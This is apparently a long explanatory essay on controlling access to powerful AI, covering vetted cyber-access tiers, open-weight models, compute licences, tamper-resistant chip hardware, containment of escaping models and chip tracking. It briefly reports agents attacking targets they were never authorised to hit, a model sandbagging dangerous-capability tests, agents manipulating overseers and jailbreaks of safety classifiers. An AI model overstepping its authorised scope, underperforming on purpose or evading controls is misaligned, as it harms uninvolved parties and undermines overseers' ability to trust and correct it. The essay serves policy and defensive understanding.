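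Other actions can go ahead if somebody can undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse its own mistakes, and the user reviews what remains at the end. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

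Undoing an action can't recover a leaked password or a payment that a thief has already withdrawn, so approval has to come before any action that risks either. Zhong and colleagues' system requests approval before an agent reads sensitive files, and a bank could request it before the first payment to a new account.

The number of dangerous actions stopped also depends on whether people can approve the ones that software has flagged. Suppose a company used Anthropic's classifier only to choose which commands to show to a person for approval. If the classifier flagged 89% of the dangerous commands and people refused 17% of those, the company would stop about 15% of all dangerous commands. Blocking everything the classifier flagged would stop 89%. People still need a way to release legitimate actions that the software has blocked, but they should have to supply a reason or new evidence, because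 if a single click were enough, they would let most of the dangerous actions through too.

For the $48,000 invoice, a good request would show the finance director that the supplier's account number differs from the one the firm paid last time, and that the new number comes from the invoice. The bank or the firm's accounting software should supply these facts, since the agent may be repeating what the fraudster wrote. Even then, she can't tell from her screen whether the supplier has really changed banks, so she has to call the supplier on a number from the firm's own records.

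The firm could use Anthropic's method to test whether the director catches fraud, by occasionally sending her a fake request that looks fraudulent but moves no money. If she approves most of these requests, the firm should stop counting her approval as a safeguard against fraud until it has changed what she sees or how often it asks for her approval.

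## Deciding who may use a powerful model

An approval gate does not help when a model's answer is itself harmful, as when a criminal asks for working attack code. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or decide beforehand who gets a model that will answer them.

Refusals work poorly for hacking because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. The wording alone doesn't show which, so OpenAI and Anthropic now also look at who is asking.

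### From application to revocation

Suppose the building firm hires a small security company to run a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the firm's payment system. The testers want a model that will write exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes what they would have to do.

Applicants first prove their identity to Anthropic. The applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the applicant's company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic then knows that a real person and a registered business are responsible for the account, but it doesn't know their intentions, and an intruder could still steal the account later. To make theft harder, OpenAI requires individuals in its own programme to register a physical security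 key.

The testers must also state their purpose and support it with evidence. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Work for clients needs separate approval. This is good evidence that the firm does penetration tests, but Anthropic still can't be sure that the owner of a particular network has agreed to one.

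Anthropic then grants a tier of access, which determines how far it relaxes its safeguards.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
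| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

A tier limits how much a dishonest user can get out of the model. However, it permits a kind of work without restricting the targets, so a tester allowed to write exploits could aim one at a stranger's server. The person using the model may also not be the one who showed a passport. On Anthropic's Team plan, for example, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation.

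Logging lets the provider find out what an account did. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It exempts some organisations from this. Even with logs, a provider may only discover an attack after it has happened.

Finally, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawing access stops further use of the account, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written and can apply for access to another company's model.

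### Mythos Preview for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

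Anthropic wanted to let them repair their software before attackers had a comparable model, because it expected such abilities to spread soon. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards.

Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but unauthorized users reached the model through a contractor's systems on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

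### Fable 5 for everyone

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice.

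Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers who were offered a reward for success found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Project Glasswing and Fable 5 were operator-side and AI-side responses to the same hacking ability, and they fail in different ways. The Discord group needed to get past Anthropic's access controls only once to use the restricted model for days. Someone who fools Fable 5's classifiers will often get only one kind of answer, but anyone with an account can keep trying. Glasswing also shut out almost all honest users, while Fable 5 disappointed a minority of them, including biologists, because Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

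Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, Americans included. An access rule can only be as precise as the identity check used to enforce it. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality controls.

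The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

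Anthropic has since combined the two approaches. A user's verified tier now determines how much the classifiers block, so users Anthropic has vetted can do work that Fable 5 would redirect to a weaker model.

### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a clear example of how vetting users changes what a model will do. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a repair has worked. GPT-5.5 refuses an unvetted user and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions, but it writes the exploit for a vetted defender. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even the vetted defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, builds the attack and tries it on a local test service.

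In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
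|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but that made almost no difference on these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse. To serve Red users, OpenAI trained a version that complies. For those users, checking who they are has to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent for everyone else.

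OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who the user is, what systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A passport and a security key help only with the user's identity, so OpenAI also restricts approved uses, monitors for misuse and keeps the model's usual refusals in place until an approved user turns on reduced refusals.

### Licences for users, cloud customers and developers

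These programmes are voluntary and each company sets its own rules. Some people would like governments to require something similar.

Under one version of a proposed "AI driver's licence", anyone who wanted to use an advanced model would take a short online course in safety and ethics, pass an exam and show ID. An international body would set the standard, independent organisations would issue licences, and companies offering advanced models would have to check users' licences. The process would take five to twelve hours. It would not include a background check, which its proposers thought would cost too much and slow adoption.

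A course like this might help the accounts employee who has never heard of prompt injection. It would do little to stop a fraudster, who can pass an exam as easily as anyone else. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that knowledge may not be enough even for careless users.

Another option is to check the customers of cloud companies, which rent out the computers that train and run large models. Banks already have to know who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks could reveal who was paying for a very large training run, but they would not cover anyone who uses their own chips, and a customer could hide behind a shell company.

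Governments can also regulate developers instead of users. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and gives its developer extra duties. This puts the burden on a few large companies, and people don't have to prove their identity to make ordinary requests. But a threshold based on training can miss later changes to a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's refusals by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20 and used far too little computation to trigger new duties.

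Personhood credentials would prove less about the user than any of these licences. A group that included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft proposed them in 2024 as a way to show an online service that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer would give each person only one credential, so a spammer could not use it to open 10,000 accounts, and a banned user would find it harder to return under a new name.

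A personhood credential cannot show that its holder is honest or competent. It cannot even show that the holder is present, because the owner could let an agent use it. World app, which offers a similar proof, failed Breckenridge and colleagues' test for that reason. Such a credential might limit how many accounts a fraudster controls, but it is no basis for granting access to a model that writes exploits.

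### Cost, privacy and exclusion

Vetting is hardest for the people with the least money and paperwork. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may find it hard to produce certifications and test reports, and can't get the higher tiers as an individual. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with subsidies and simpler checks for the lower tiers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and its other participants, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits help pay for using the model, but they don't help a skilled tester without the right documents pass the vetting.

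Privacy matters especially to security researchers, because their conversations with a model may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. An intruder who obtained those conversations would learn how to break into other people's systems. Anthropic promises not to train on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control. That would reduce how much sensitive material is held in one place, though the provider would still have to see enough of it to detect misuse.

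The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. A handful of companies are deciding which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic widened the programme from about 50 organisations to more than 200 companies and governments by June, and in October it opened tiers to anyone who met published requirements. Published requirements are fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still judges the applications and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such large security projects.

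Abolishing the tiers might not help the people left out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders already faced high refusal rates from leading models. Without a way to tell defenders from attackers, developers would have to refuse more defenders or help more attackers.

### Models that need no permission

All of these checks depend on a company that can turn a user away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer has no account to verify or revoke and no log to read. The user can run the model without any outside classifier and train the model to stop refusing requests.

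Such models are no longer weak substitutes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Anthropic found that other models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. In June the American think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

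American companies use these models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb told investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models that it deployed.

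Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so their use would not appear in sales figures. They had not broken any access rule, because none existed. The chairs worry mainly about dependence on China and hidden security flaws. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before officials acted. The chairs want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own. That would reduce the dependence, but it would make it even harder to decide who may use a good model, because anyone could download the new ones too.

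Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine safety. If people can't use a model through a supervised service, they may turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or copies on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. Countries that can't afford to train large models would lose one of their few ways to build their own AI capacity. A House committee aide quoted on Slashdot raised a related concern, that American companies and defenders might have to choose between American models that are expensive or restricted and Chinese models that are cheap and capable.

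The evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions make the world less safe. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools. Neither figure shows how many people obeyed the rules, or what those who evaded them would have done with open access. Gomes is also arguing against restrictions that come without a supervised alternative. The alternatives Gomes proposes include safeguards built into chips and subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which is similar to what the vetting programmes offer.

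Open weights limit what vetting can achieve. A criminal denied access to Mythos 5 loses only the capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks. If open models take six months to catch up, defenders have that time to fix the flaws Mythos 5 finds, so even a temporary restriction helps. Governments could try to lengthen that period. In July, CNAS cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed curbs on overseas access to Chinese companies' most advanced models, including a ban on public release. Such a ban could stop the next model from spreading, but no government can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

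### A vetted user with a misbehaving agent

Suppose Anthropic approves the building firm's testers for Red Team Access. They are honest, their certificates are real and the firm has given written permission for the test. One of them tells an agent to find a way into the payment system. The agent discovers that a supplier's server holds a password it could use and breaks into that server, although the supplier had not agreed to the test.

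Every access check worked. The right person signed in from the right company, for the stated purpose, at a tier that allows exploits. The log records the attack under the tester's name, and Anthropic can close the account once somebody notices. None of this would have stopped the agent, because the checks apply to the person who started it, but the agent chose the target. The same would be true if hidden text on a web page had redirected the agent.

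Vetting can even leave such an agent with fewer restraints than an ordinary user's agent. The provider has relaxed its classifiers for the account and expects attacks from it, so an attack on the wrong server looks much like the approved work. In AISI's tests in July, for example, the cyber classifiers were off and the agents attacked outsiders whom AISI had never asked them to attack. No vetting programme would have had reason to reject AISI, which is a government research institute.

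OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding agent to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before they run. It also advises them to keep agents away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and to specify which systems an agent may access. The testers could run their agent on a machine whose network connection reaches only the building firm's addresses. The agent could not then connect to the supplier's server, no matter who had signed in.

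## Permissions and off-switches built into AI hardware

Someone running a downloaded model has no account to close, but still needs chips to run it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain for these chips as narrow and suited to monitoring. Some researchers want to build permissions into the chips, so that a chip stops working unless its owner holds a valid licence. The most ambitious versions are still proposals and prototypes. American law may soon require a much simpler feature that reports a chip's approximate location.

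### How a compute licence works

As Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme explain in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a chip can check a compute licence without contacting anyone. In outline, it would work like this:

1. An authority, such as a regulator, decides how many arithmetic operations to allow. It writes down that budget, an expiry date and the serial numbers of the chips, and signs the result with its private key.
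2. The owner loads the licence. Each chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in it, and does not start if the check fails.
3. As the chip works, it counts its operations and subtracts them from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero or the expiry date passes, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The count has to be hard to reset. If the owner could erase it by cutting the power, or turn back the chip's clock, one licence would last forever. The chip therefore needs a counter that survives a restart, a clock the owner cannot change and a record of the licences it has already used.

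Suppose an AI company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

A licence for 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would last

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. If the licence also expired after 30 days, the budget would run out first. If technical problems reduced the chips to 30% of their top speed, the licence would expire first, after about 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

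The licence works as an off-switch because it expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any stop signal. They consider a time-limited licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the authority can stop the chip by not renewing the licence.

The drawback is delay. If the regulator discovered on the second day that the company was training something dangerous, the company could continue for nearly four more weeks. A one-day licence would allow a much faster shutdown, but the regulator would have to issue a new one every day, and a failure of its own computers could stop every chip that depended on them.

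The amount of computation used in training is also only a rough measure of danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would use licences and similar tools to prevent training above a threshold. They acknowledge that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever tests show that developers have matched earlier models with less computation.

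### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

A licence limits how much work a chip does, whatever the work is. In research commissioned by the British government agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could also check some facts about the work.

The manufacturer would seal each AI chip, its memory and a second chip, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system would wipe the secret keys on both chips, so the device could no longer sign anything. The tamper-detection system could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. It would be separate from the guarantee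 processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts to prove how a company trained a model. Suppose three groups of chips perform 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations to train a model. Each group sends its receipts along with its results, and a guarantee processor adds up the operations. It can then sign a statement that training took fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

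The company might also have to prove that it did not secretly train a larger model. It could do this by collecting receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and showing that too little capacity was left for another large run.

Some claims are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | Can the guarantee processor check it? |
|---|---|
| Training took fewer than 10^25 operations | Yes, by adding up receipts |
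| The developer trained the model on particular data | Yes, by recording a hash of the data, though an auditor may have to see the data itself |
| A group of chips did no AI work last month | Yes, from receipts for all their work |
| The model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities | Yes, but the developer may have trained the model to underperform |
| The model is safe | Not until someone can define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to test |
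| The user is looking for software flaws in order to repair them | No, because an attacker's search could look the same |

The processor could be used only to help its owner prove claims to other people, or it could enforce rules. For example, it could block any operation that would take a training run over its limit, or stop a powerful model from leaving the sealed devices unencrypted. Authorised parties could change the rules through signed updates. A device could stop working if its owner had not installed an update for, say, three months.

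Developers might still find ways around a limit. A mixture of experts is a system that contains several neural networks and sends each request to one or more of them. A company could train each network as if it were a separate model, and the chips could not easily detect that the networks belonged together. Petrie and colleagues think that dividing a system into smaller parts would make it less capable, so a stricter limit might make up for this loophole. They also suggest requiring developers to report their training runs, since a regulator might then notice many similar runs happening at once.

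The researchers are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, but they expect strong physical security and reliable checks could take several years to develop. They also expect flexHEGs to govern only the AI that uses the most computation, because determined people will always be able to get some chips outside the system.

### Why the original design was infeasible

David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the paper's authors, originally had a more ambitious design in mind, in which chips would enforce rules agreed between countries and have no software bugs or physical weaknesses. The chips would do all the checking themselves and never report to anyone, so governments wouldn't need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, to stop a later government from using the chips for surveillance.

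Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them against a developer who is trying to cheat. Some information therefore has to go to people who can judge it. It would also be unreasonable to assume a new device was flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some devices in person, and they would need a register of owners and locations to find them. These changes give up much of the privacy the original design was supposed to protect.

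Restricting future rules would be difficult too. Engineers would need a formal language that could define a "backdoor" or "phoning home", and a layer of software to enforce those definitions. Nobody could update that layer, so it would have to be right the first time. Even if engineers managed this, the governments that set the rules might refuse to limit their own choices, and some might see the limits as a violation of their sovereignty.

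The researchers conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original is to use the devices for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and leave out forced updates. This would protect owners better but would also remove the off-switch. Other countries could find out that a developer had broken an agreement, but they would need sanctions or other pressure to stop the developer.

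### Approving a run, a period or a shutdown

A chip could require signatures from several parties before it starts a large training run. In one of Petrie and colleagues' versions, all or most of a group of governments would have to sign. They could approve one specific run or, after an audit, grant a developer a licence that covered whatever it did until the licence expired. As with a permissive action link, the hardware would stay locked until someone supplied a code from outside.

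If large training runs on these chips required signatures from both the United States and China, neither country could start one alone. But either could eventually leave the arrangement by making chips without the lock. After approving a run, the governments would have no control over what the finished model did unless the hardware also restricted where and how the model could operate.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, prefers fixed limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes capping training at 10^27 operations and a model's running speed at 10^20 operations a second, with hardware security features to help enforce the caps. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take almost eight years to reach the training cap. The speed cap equals the combined full speed of 100,000 of those chips. The main human decision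 would be where to set the caps. Nobody would approve a model's individual actions or be allowed to authorize exceeding a cap.

Chandra and colleagues would ask the people whom an AI agent affects whether it should keep running. In each period, verified individuals contribute amounts of a special currency for or against the agent. If the contributions on one side are c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

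S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Five supporters who contribute 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who contributes 36, more than the supporters' combined 20, produces only 36. The formula therefore favours breadth of support over wealth. If supporters lead by a large enough margin, the agent receives a compute licence for the next period, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

This would let people approve a period of operation, but it would be a poor way to stop a disaster. The researchers limit it to agents whose effects are reversible, and they exclude catastrophic harm. They say the central open problem is that an agent might manipulate the people voting on it. Voters need honest information about the agent, and much of that information may come from the agent's own behaviour.

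*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is a design for containing a model that may be trying to escape. The model runs under a hypervisor, software that controls which parts of a computer other programs can reach. *Guillotine* calls for designing the hypervisor and the hardware together, so that the model can't study either one for weaknesses. In case this fails, the design has physical fail-safes, such as electromechanical switches that disconnect the network cables. In an extreme case, operators could flood the data centre and destroy the machines.

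These fail-safes only shut a model down. Using them is faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but someone has to recognise the danger first. Cutting a cable also cannot recall an email the model has already sent or delete a copy it has made elsewhere. None of these hardware permissions requires a person to approve individual actions, such as the $48,000 payment.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

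The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. To detect this, officials could periodically check whether an exported chip is still near where its buyer said it would be.

The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. The landmark measures how long this takes. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, and the chip is within 750 km. It cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. The chip is probably much closer than 750 km, because signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre and rarely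 take the shortest route.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the landmark but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. Petrie and colleagues expect the method to locate most chips only to within a country, unless the landmark is very close.

A fast answer is reliable evidence of a chip's location only if the private key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue. Someone who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

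Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in China could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

In September 2026 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed several ways of locating chips. They favoured a central system that sends signals to chips, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* estimates that the cost of this approach would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But the researchers found significant shortcomings that they think policymakers have largely overlooked. They recommend that a certified third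 party run the servers, since a chip company running its own might have a conflict of interest.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks like these. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would make businesses track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote on it within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures in the bill and that members of both parties support them.

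The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses. The Commerce Department would have a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could detect illegal diversion. Either location signals from the chip or periodic audits of the buyer's premises would meet this requirement. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

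Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise. Predictable visits give a smuggler time to hide the evidence. This matters more if the department makes inspections its main check.

The chip industry opposes the act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the act, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster says the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond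 when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Foster wants the act to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But other evidence suggests basic tracking is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also argues that the industry's demand for tests at global scale before any requirement takes effect is impossible to meet, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology globally unless they are required to.

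In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips in data centres and can indicate where they are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that customers could choose whether to use it. A year later, IANS reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

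This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but a determined smuggler could buy chips through a shell company and never install the software. A missing report would still be a useful lead if someone were responsible for noticing it. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed owners several times.

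The act would let officials find out where a chip went, but it would not give them a way to turn it off. Foster has long wanted that power, and in May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. He now says that in 2027 he will introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip.

### Chips that already exist

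Rules for new chips do not affect the large number already in use. Nvidia's own software also has more limited support for older chips. Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but supports attestation, a signed proof of a chip's identity, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A Hopper chip such as the H100 can send data about itself, but the service cannot obtain that proof from it.

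Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could add a secure processor to existing chips, and that one version might take less than two years to design and test. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect whether anyone removes them. These inspections could begin immediately, but the data centres' owners would have to let the inspectors in.

Another proposal is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry the text of users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that thousands of chips have to exchange when they train a model together. The owner would need to make only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read the owner's code. However, researchers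 are getting better at training models across scattered groups of chips, so a limit that works now may need tightening.

Older chips will become less useful for training leading models if the largest runs keep growing, but they will still run downloaded models, including those that developers release years from now. Hardware permissions are therefore better suited to controlling the next large training run than a criminal with a few dozen old chips.

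### Tampering

The owner of a licensed chip has it in their own building and can spend months trying to break into it. A government that owns such chips can also hire excellent engineers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers attackers who corrupt the factory, divert chips to a secret data centre or secretly alter chips in a known data centre.

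To catch a corrupted factory, they suggest that inspectors test one finished device in every 1,000 and examine its circuits in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, the chance that inspectors would test at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Training a leading model in secret would require many compromised chips, so random testing has a reasonable chance of exposing the attempt. But stealing a powerful model from the protected system might take only one compromised device, and the same test would find that device only 0.1% of the time. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other measures, such as sending each customer a random selection of devices, so an attacker cannot predict where a compromised one will go.

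Governments would also worry that the designers had left a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of countries could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would check everything, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The rivals could also nest their enclosures one inside the other. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the parts might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which buyers might accept if they couldn't get the chips otherwise.

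### Control of the switch

An off-switch also gives power to anyone who takes control of it. Chinese regulators raised this fear in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. They cited unnamed American experts who said the company could track its chips and disable them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia introduced its location software that December and said it had no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). The part that runs on customers' machines can read data but not change settings, and Nvidia published the code for that part so that customers could check this.

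A compute licence cannot avoid the problem in this way, because its purpose is to stop the chip. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the controls but leave everyone's chips running. An attacker could also prevent the authority from issuing renewals, which could eventually stop every chip that needed one, including those in hospitals and banks.

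Long licences reduce the second danger because owners and officials have until the expiry date to fix the problem. Petrie and colleagues also propose baseline permissions that would survive expiry, allowing small clusters and any model the authorities had already approved as safe to keep running. A hospital could then continue to use an approved model even if the authority disappeared. But so could anyone else, and nobody could reliably withdraw the approval if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

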